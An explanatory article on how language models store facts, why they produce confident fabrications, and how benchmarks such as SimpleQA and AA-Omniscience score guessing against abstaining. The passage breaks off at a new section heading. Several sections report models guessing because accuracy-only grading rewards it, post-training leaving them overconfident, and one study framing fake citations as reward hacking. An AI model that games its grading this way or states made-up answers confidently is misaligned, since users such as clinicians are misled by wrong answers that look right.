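# Pre-Trained Knowledge and Fabricated Output in Language Models Used for Decision Support

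## What a language model remembers and why it sometimes invents

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Lawyers, doctors and analysts use them for decision support, where the output serves as advice and a person makes the decision and is responsible for it. Much of that advice relies on facts the model absorbed in training. The process that recalls those facts also produces false statements that sound just as specific, and most methods of suppressing them also suppress some true statements.

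Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a rarely prescribed drug. The drug's current label sets the limit at 40 mg, and an older label allowed 60 mg. The assistant replies "50 mg", which is a believable number in the right unit, and nothing in the reply shows that it is wrong.

### How facts get into the weights

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, a training algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next word a little more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand. Training links "Michael Jordan" to basketball because the link helps the model predict the words that follow the name. According to *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), the name activates an internal feature, and the weights leading out of that feature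 add associated facts, such as his team, the Chicago Bulls, to the representation the model uses to predict the next word.

Researchers still disagree about where models store facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can store them in the vectors that represent names, while a later component only selects the relevant attribute. The model in that study had a single layer and learned random pairings, so the result shows what is possible more than how ChatGPT works. Wherever a fact is stored, it is an association spread over numbers, without the source and date of a reference book entry. Facts that a model can produce from its weights alone, without documents or search, are its parametric knowledge.

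A model's weights can store only a limited amount of knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the limit at 2 bits per parameter, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later measured about 3.6 for GPT-type models. Better training methods can fit reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that arbitrary facts cannot be compressed this way. A model cannot work out an institution's founding year by reasoning, and specifying that year takes about 9 bits even after implausible centuries are ruled out. A maximum dose is largely this kind of fact. Li also tracked one set of such facts across successive models. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly stated that a certain Chinese university's hacking contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet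 listed nineteen real ones.

Whether a language model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact occurs in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a fact's expected update to the model's weights is proportional to its frequency, so common facts produce steady updates and rare ones produce a few erratic ones. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked models through pre-training, found that they forgot some facts they had seen more than a thousand times and learned some they had seen ten times or fewer.

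Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effect of frequency and size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had an automated service check whether the references existed. Each answer got a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models that suited the main analysis, the scores followed

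$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for its frequency in training data), and σ is an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. On those figures, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as moving to a topic with some 1,600 times as many papers.

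The formula accounts for only about 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues explain it in terms of signal and noise. In their account, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and recalling one brings interference from the others. Recall improves with frequency, which strengthens the signal, and with network size, which reduces the noise. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others, and the study could not vary the training text to test it. Smith co-founded the checking service, but his co-authors compared it with human raters and found no fabricated reference that it had passed as real.

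When the signal is too weak, the model still has to produce a next word, so it produces one that is common in sentences of that kind. The small model Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often retrieve a real paper but get the year or a co-author wrong. This is closer to the pharmacist's case, where the drug was right but the number was wrong. Some guessing of this sort provably follows from the statistics of training. Scores improve slowly with model size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 scholarly works. By the fitted curve, closing that gap through size alone would take tens of trillions of parameters.

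### Why the knowledge stops, and goes stale before that

Text written after a model's pre-training ends, a date called the knowledge cutoff, does not affect its weights. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that developers seldom update a model after releasing it and instead release a new one.

The cutoff is not a sharp boundary. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of older and newer clinical guidelines. Accuracy on the current recommendation declined steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. They suggest that the likely cause is again frequency, since a new guideline has had little time to gather citations, while the one it replaced has years of them. A label change shortly before the cutoff may therefore be nearly as absent from a model as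 one made after the cutoff.

A model can also give an old fact when it has learned the new one. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 in July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 had the reform in memory, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Putting a date in the question raised the share, in some models to 100%. Nobody has shown that adding a date also works for questions about doses, but the pharmacist loses little by adding "under the label in force in December 2026".

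Medicine has many such reversals. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug lost its American approval for that use. A model trained mostly on the earlier literature has good support in its training text for advice that is now out of date.

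Post-training follows pre-training and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This stage largely governs how the model uses its knowledge, including whether it answers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* notes that post-training can encourage caution on rare topics. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites growing evidence that it also leaves models more overconfident than they were after pre-training.

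### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, stresses that such content is plausible and usually gives no sign that the model made it up. Definitions differ beyond this, which affects what each study counts as a hallucination.

Definitions of hallucination differ in what the output has to contradict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the text in the prompt, as when the pharmacist pastes in the current label and the assistant still answers "60 mg". It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the prompt can neither support nor refute it, as with "50 mg" when no label ever gave that figure. On this definition, an assistant that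 answers "60 mg" from memory because its training text contained only the old label is wrong but has not hallucinated. The paper's example of such an error is a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. Yona and colleagues use "extrinsic" for errors about the real world, so the outdated 60 mg would count. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to an engineer, because the outdated answer calls for giving the model newer information, while the invented one calls for getting it to hold back when it doesn't know.

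A hallucination can also be true. In translation and summarising, researchers have long asked for faithfulness, meaning consistency with the source, and *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) treats any unfaithful output as a hallucination, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the pharmacist's leaflet omits the maximum dose, but the model's summary of it gives the correct figure, 40 mg. The leaflet does not support that figure, but a reader who trusts the summary will believe that it does.

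Yona and colleagues propose a narrower definition of hallucination that includes only confident errors. "Possibly 50 mg, but I am not sure" would then be a hypothesis for the pharmacist to check. This makes sense because the harm comes largely from misplaced trust. However, a developer could cut the hallucination rate by adding doubtful phrases without correcting any errors, and the phrases help only if busy people heed them.

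### Four ways to answer, and what each can cost

Faced with the pharmacist's question, an assistant can answer from memory, answer from a document, answer with a stated doubt, or decline.

A language model can answer from memory quickly and without other tools, but when its memory fails, the pharmacist gets a wrong number that looks right. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that the chatbot Doubao advised leaving two hours between the HIV drug rilpivirine and antacids, where guidelines require four. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested the free 2025 versions of six chatbots on three difficult antibiotic cases in kidney patients. When the same investigator repeated the same prompt to the same chatbot, the recommended daily dose varied by as much as 1000%. Experts often give ranges for such questions too, but not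 ranges that wide.

Systems that answer from documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a collection for passages relevant to the question, place them in the prompt, and have the model write its answer from them. A current drug label in the prompt supplies information that was rare in the training data or newer than the training cutoff, and the pharmacist can check the answer against it. But the search may retrieve an outdated label, or the label of a similar product, and the wrong answer then comes with a citation. The model may also fail to use a correct document properly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated guideline text. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even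 in the strongest model, the two rates differed by 20 percentage points.

The assistant can give a likely answer without vouching for it if it states its doubt. The usual requirement for this to be useful is calibration, meaning that over many answers the stated confidence matches the share that are correct. Suppose the assistant labels 50 doses "80% sure" in a month. It is well calibrated at that level if 40 of them are correct, and overconfident if only 30 are. Even with 40 correct, ten doses are wrong, and calibration does not show which ten. Identifying them takes a separate property, called discrimination. In Hambrick and colleagues' test, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none. Claude's practice is surely more honest, but a warning on every answer does not help the pharmacist choose which ones to look up.

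Finally, a model can abstain, for example by answering "I don't know", but the pharmacist may then miss a correct answer. Guan and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an option in their guideline questions. GPT-4o chose it 37% of the time and chose an outdated recommendation 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 never chose it and chose outdated recommendations 17% of the time, but it was right on 71% of questions, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. An abstention delays the pharmacist by a minute if the label is on the shelf behind her, but may leave her without an answer when she needs one if it isn't.

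### Why the memory has to stay

A language model's memory cannot be switched off to try to prevent inventions and make it work from documents alone, because the same weights carry the facts, the grammar and the ability to reason. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) comes closest to separating them. Its design moves rare facts into a separate bank of parameters and fetches only the portion relevant to the text at hand, but common knowledge stays in the main weights.

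Even a model that can search needs background knowledge to understand the question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge and hallucination by a firm that benchmarks AI models, gives the example of a query about "MCP". In context, the letters clearly mean Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve irrelevant documents. A pharmacist's question can cause the same problem. She may use an abbreviation or a foreign brand name, and the answer may differ between the ordinary and the slow-release tablet, which a model has to know before it can search for the right label.

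The model also needs some way to estimate its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues argue that without this, a system cannot determine when a search is worthwhile, and will either look up everything or skip a search it needed.

A model's memory can also help it catch errors in a document. Suppose a scanned label reads "400 mg" because a smudge was read as a zero. A model that hasn't learned the drug's usual dose range will copy the figure, while one that associates the drug with doses of around 40 mg has grounds to flag it. Phan and Nguyen's Vietnamese questions offer some evidence that memory helps in this way. When they supplied old and new passages together, small models with no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 0–5% for five models that knew of it. Those five also differed from the small models in size or maker, so knowledge may not explain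 the whole difference. Memory can also give a model grounds to doubt a correct document, as when it has learned the old 60 mg limit and the label correctly says 40 mg.

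## The birthday example: a statistical account of why models guess

On 11 May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. They tried three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, was born in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this test and explains the result in two steps. Pre-training leads a model to guess at facts it had no way to learn, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Post-training then leaves much of the guessing in place, because nearly all the influential tests of language models give a lucky guess more credit than "I don't know". The claim about pre-training is a theorem, while the one about post-training is mostly an argument about incentives, with thinner evidence.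 The same four researchers published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### Writing compared with judging

The theorem compares writing valid text with telling valid text from invalid text. Roughly, a calibrated model that is bad at telling the two apart must also be bad at writing valid text.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts of some kind, such as sentences that give a person's birthday, into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of erroneous ones. They assume that the training text comes entirely from *V*. This favours the model, since real training text contains mistakes that it can copy. The error rate, err, is the probability that a text the model writes belongs to *E*.

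In the judging task, Is-It-Valid, half of the examples are texts from the training source, which count as valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. A classifier labels each example as valid or an error, and err_iiv is the share it gets wrong.

Nobody trains a language model for this task, but any language model can do it, because it gives every text some probability. If that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of erroneous texts, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The threshold is the probability each error would get from a model that wrote nothing but errors and chose evenly among them. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

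$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid texts and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a special sense that comes up again below. For a calibrated model δ is zero.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error, which happens only when the model generates that text with probability above 1/|*E*|. The text appears in the Is-It-Valid task with probability only 1/(2|*E*|), so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is rejecting a valid text. Twice the contribution of these rejections to err_iiv equals the share of training text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same share of its own output below the threshold. Each valid text there has probability at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts account for at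 most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the threshold consists of errors.

Suppose the training data doesn't include a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the examples, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound then puts err at 1 − 1/364 or more, which is about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%. For a drug with ten plausible maximum doses and no information about which is right, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 89% and an actual error rate of 90%.

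The proof applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts the next word or uses the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It also explains why models seldom misspell a word but often get a date wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so err_iiv is low, but birthdays follow no such pattern. Errors also occur when a pattern exists but a particular model is poorly suited to it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It reads text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

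### Facts that appear once

Calculating the bound requires the classifier's error rate. For facts without a pattern, the training data provide an estimate of it. Kalai and colleagues model such facts as questions that each have one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of candidates and independently of the other answers, so knowing a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict another. They estimate the error rate with the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*.

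The facts seen only once matter because they show roughly how much the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one of the *N* examples is removed at random, its birthday is missing from the rest exactly when the example was a singleton. So if 20% of the examples are singletons, about 20% of further examples from the same source will concern birthdays that the training data never gave.

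On those birthdays the classifier can do no better than chance. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that a model's output cannot depend on an answer missing from its data. One may as well imagine that somebody draws the missing answers after training has ended, when the classifier's verdicts no longer change. On average those verdicts are then wrong half the time. Twice err_iiv therefore comes to at least about the probability of an unseen question, which is about sr. With a probability of at least 99%,

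$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Two corrections lower this minimum. For birthdays, 2/|*E*| subtracts half a percentage point. The term in *N* subtracts 12 points with a million training examples, which leaves a minimum of about 8%, but only 1.5 points with a hundred million.

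The errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text. They need not fall on the birthdays that appeared once, since the model may have memorised all of those. The estimate also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails.

The formula is much weaker for the pharmacist's question. With nine wrong candidates, 2/|*E*| is 22 points, which is more than the singleton rate of 20%, so the formula no longer gives a guaranteed minimum error rate. Models still guess, though, and one that picks evenly among ten doses for a drug it never saw is wrong nine times in ten. A good model can do better than an even guess because doses follow some patterns, such as tablet sizes and the limits for related drugs.

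The once-seen theory has more trouble explaining fabricated references. Authors and publishers mention a paper in many places, so few papers should be singletons, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues blame the model rather than the data, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Smith and colleagues similarly attribute invented references to interference between overlapping concepts. The singleton rate is therefore a lower bound on the error rate but a poor predictor of it. The *Nature* version cites a follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between singletons, calibration and errors.

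### What the calibration term assumes

All of this requires δ to be small. Let *A* be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies in *A* and the share of the training text that lies there. Calibration in this sense concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not phrases like "80% sure" in an answer. It is a weak requirement, because even a model that gives every text the same probability, regardless of its training data, meets it perfectly.

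Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes δ small. If the model writes texts in *A* too often, lowering all their probabilities by one common factor and raising the others to compensate would improve its predictions of the training text. Pre-training consists of finding such improvements, and this is one of the simplest, so a well-trained network should have nothing left to gain from it. δ equals the slope of the training loss in the direction of this adjustment. The argument depends on the network being flexible enough to make the adjustment and on training having settled. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the pre-trained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

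Pharmacists, however, consult models that have been through post-training, which can raise δ and so remove the lower bound on the error rate. The *Nature* version states that a model behaving as its developers intend should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore explains where the guesses come from, but not why they remain in a finished product.

### How right-or-wrong grading keeps the guesses

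Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" never has the best expected score. A guess at an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. If the pharmacist's assistant gives 40 mg a 30% chance of being right, answering "40 mg" has an expected score of 0.3. The proof is short and also covers models that can search, because a search sometimes finds nothing. Developers choose their data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that models are always in "test-taking" mode. The rewards developers use in training can have the same flaw.

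"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a June 2025 survey of ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some invented facts could score 5 or 6.

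Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that guesses more, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that the older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, despite making more than three times as many errors. When the researchers added an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and scored higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower original score came from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge.

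This shows that choosing a model by its accuracy can lead to the wrong choice, but not how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from developers trying to raise accuracy. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the *Nature* experiments compare finished models without retraining any of them.

### Stating the price of an error

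The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the scoring rule into the question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1−*t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. An examiner who wants a certain penalty *L* can work backwards, with *t* = *L*/(1+*L*). Students who sat exams with negative marking will recognise the scheme.

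Suppose the pharmacist's assistant has "40 mg" as its candidate answer and can estimate the chance that it is correct. The table gives the expected score for answering "40 mg".

| Target *t* | Penalty for an error | 60% chance of being right | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in *Nature*.)

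At 80%, the assistant should answer under the two lower targets and decline under the highest. Which target suits a pharmacy depends on what else the pharmacist can do. If she can check the label on the shelf, a correct answer saves her a minute and a wrong one may injure a patient, so the penalty should be far above 9. If she has no label to check, the answer is worth more and the target should be lower. Kalai and colleagues accept that a benchmark cannot account for such circumstances. They would rather state a somewhat arbitrary target than leave it unstated, because a single model can do well at every stated target, but there is no best balance between answering and declining when the target is unstated.

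The scheme depends on how well the model estimates its own chance of being right, and the *Nature* experiment suggests that models do this poorly. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 all four had negative scores, which is worse than if they had always answered "I don't know". The pharmacist can add the penalties to her prompt, but on this evidence she shouldn't trust the model to apply them well.

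The same experiment was meant to show that stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt safeguards. In the safeguard it used, the model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard looked harmful in all four models. Grok 4, for instance, dropped from 49% to 36%. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

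However, the safeguard improved scores even more when the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the model, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Where the stated penalty was zero, they replaced the abstention step with one that picks the better of two answers, so accuracy unsurprisingly no longer suffered. The experiment provides good evidence for penalising errors. The evidence for announcing the penalty comes more from the models without the safeguard, all of which scored better under a penalty of 1 when told about it. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users seldom state a threshold, so a test without one is closer to real use.

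### Whether invention is inevitable

A model that always says "I don't know" never invents anything. The theorem does not rule out such a model because its δ is large, since all its output is one sentence that is rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that declines everything else. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem rules out a system that matches the full range of its training text, covers facts it never saw, and also makes no errors.

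Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does little by itself to prevent hallucination. They work in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, and define a model's innovation as the probability that it produces a statement absent from the training data. If all the training statements are true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, however large the training set, so it can avoid hallucinating only by repeating statements from its training data.

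This conclusion assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong when a model can work out a correct answer it has not seen, such as "17 × 23 = 391" or a dose calculated from a patient's weight and a rule it has learned.

Another line of theory finds a similar trade-off without using such probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, imagine an opponent who chooses a "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates. The opponent reveals the strings one at a time, and the generator has to produce new strings from the same set. Gold and Angluin had shown that it is generally impossible to identify the chosen language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the generator can still reach a point after which everything it produces is valid.

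Suppose every candidate language consists of the multiples of some secret number, and the opponent has shown 12 and 30. The secret number could be 1, 2, 3 or 6. The generator can safely say 36, 42 or 48 without knowing which, because multiples of 6 are valid in all four cases. But if the secret number is 2, this strategy will miss valid numbers such as 14. In this toy case, more examples eventually identify the secret number. With richer lists of candidate languages, the uncertainty may never end, and the generator may have to limit itself to an ever sparser part of the language.

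Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether that retreat is avoidable. They call a generator consistent if the chance that it can produce an invalid string or repeat a training string goes to zero as its training set grows. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. They prove that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-word predictors can have both. An assistant for pharmacists could stay consistent by discussing only the few hundred best-documented drugs, but it would be useless for a rarely prescribed one.

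They also found that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable collection if the generator sees examples of invalid strings labeled as invalid. Pre-training text has no such labels, but feedback in post-training can supply them. This gives some theoretical reason for hope about post-training, though the result concerns what happens with unlimited examples and doesn't quantify the errors of any actual assistant.

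Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its design or training. Their main proof is a diagonal argument of the kind Cantor used for infinite sets. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question.

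The logic is sound, but it has little bearing on drug labels. The proof constructs a truth specifically so that the models fail, and it counts every output except the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know." A second theorem extends the failures to infinitely many questions per model. As printed, its indexing rule reaches each model only once, although a standard fix would repair it. Even infinitely many failures can be rare in practice. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) cites work by Suzuki and colleagues showing that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

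Mohsin and colleagues make a better argument, based on undecidable problems. No computer program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to every such question will be wrong infinitely often, but a model can avoid this if it is allowed to decline some questions, which reduces its coverage.

Karpowicz's own theorem applies only when the parts of a network all contest the same fact. He models these parts as bidders competing to shape the answer, and shows that no way of combining them can be truthful, avoid unearned confidence, involve every relevant part and give the best available answer all at once. The failure may be an invented detail, a needlessly weak reply or excess confidence in a correct answer, so the theorem doesn't establish that the model will say anything false. A pharmacist needs to know how often the number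 is wrong, and for that the bound based on facts seen only once in training is more informative than any of these results.

### Objections, and what has changed since

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct rebuttal, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination comes from the transformer's design and that no change in scoring can eliminate it. In their view, a transformer has to produce some continuation and has no internal means of detecting that it lacks a fact. When it outputs "I don't know", they argue, it is only reproducing another familiar pattern. They propose an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured body of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests.

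Part of this rebuttal is mistaken. Half of the 2025 paper is a proof that pre-training produces errors before any grading takes place, but the rebuttal presents OpenAI's position as though incentives were the only cause. The SimpleQA figures also count against the claim that abstentions have no basis in what the model knows. Without an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the test, and its totals imply that it was right on only about 9% of those additional questions, so it had evidently been abstaining on questions it was likely to get wrong.

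Still, more than half of the answers the model gave when it could have abstained were wrong, so there is still a case for outside checking. But an oracle can only check facts that someone has already written down. If a complete, current database of maximum doses exists, the pharmacist can look up the dose herself without asking the model.

The *Nature* version appeared four months after the rebuttal but doesn't cite it. It still describes hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". Its new experiment bears on the dispute only indirectly, by showing that models adjust their abstentions when the stated stakes change.

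A more modest criticism seems to me harder to answer.

Kalai and colleagues name two causes of guessing, a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive not to admit this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they did not separate the two by experiment, and tries to do so by comparing questions about real works too obscure for the model to recall with questions that have no answer. Recall is about equally poor in both cases, and only the honest answer differs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that post-training rewards what human raters like, and that raters prefer answers that agree with them, a cause that right-or-wrong grading leaves out.

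Changes to benchmarks have so far been mostly peripheral. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test also penalises wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests like this have little effect while the main ones still reward guessing. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error beside its accuracy figure, though a model could achieve perfect calibration by getting every answer wrong and reporting zero confidence in each. The exam's main metric is still accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score.

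## AA-Omniscience: measuring what models know and how often they guess

AA-Omniscience tests how well models answer hard factual questions without documents or tools, and counts wrong answers separately from refusals. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The firm chose these domains partly because people working in them increasingly use language models, and partly for their economic weight, since together they account for 44% of American wages.

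### Making and grading the questions

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the AA-Omniscience questions, whereas people wrote those for SimpleQA. The program took facts from authoritative publications, turned each into a question with one short answer, such as a name, date or number, and then revised or discarded its drafts. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the program narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the last modification date of the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depends on having seen a particular page, not on knowing Python.

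Artificial Analysis also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, so the scores describe how models behave near the limits of their knowledge. A model that gets 20% of these questions wrong would probably get a much smaller share of a pharmacist's routine questions wrong. The benchmark mostly measures recall of obscure facts. Fewer than 2% of the original questions concern something first published in 2025, so it is a poor guide to whether a model's answers reflect a revised guideline. The firm also acknowledges that most sources come from English-speaking countries and that the questions' wording may favor models related to the one that wrote them.

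The prompt names the topic, asks for only the answer, and says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. It doesn't say how much better, so each model has to set its own threshold for answering. A second model then grades every reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, so a reply of 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

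Two details of the grading affect what counts as a hallucination. First, the grader's instructions classify a reply as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two candidates, one of them right. "Possibly 50 mg, but I am not sure" would presumably get the same grade, so the benchmark comes close to the narrow definition of Yona and colleagues, under which only confident errors are hallucinations. Second, the grader is strict about precision. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a programming library, it has to mark "1.5" as incorrect, so some of the supposed hallucinations are only incomplete answers.

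The test's original grader was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, which agreed with human graders better than the three alternatives Artificial Analysis tried. In August 2026, the firm switched the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna and reported that most models' scores on its overall index, which combines several benchmarks, changed by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with the 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Outsiders can still run a public sample. Across 86 models, net scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on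 the private ones.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

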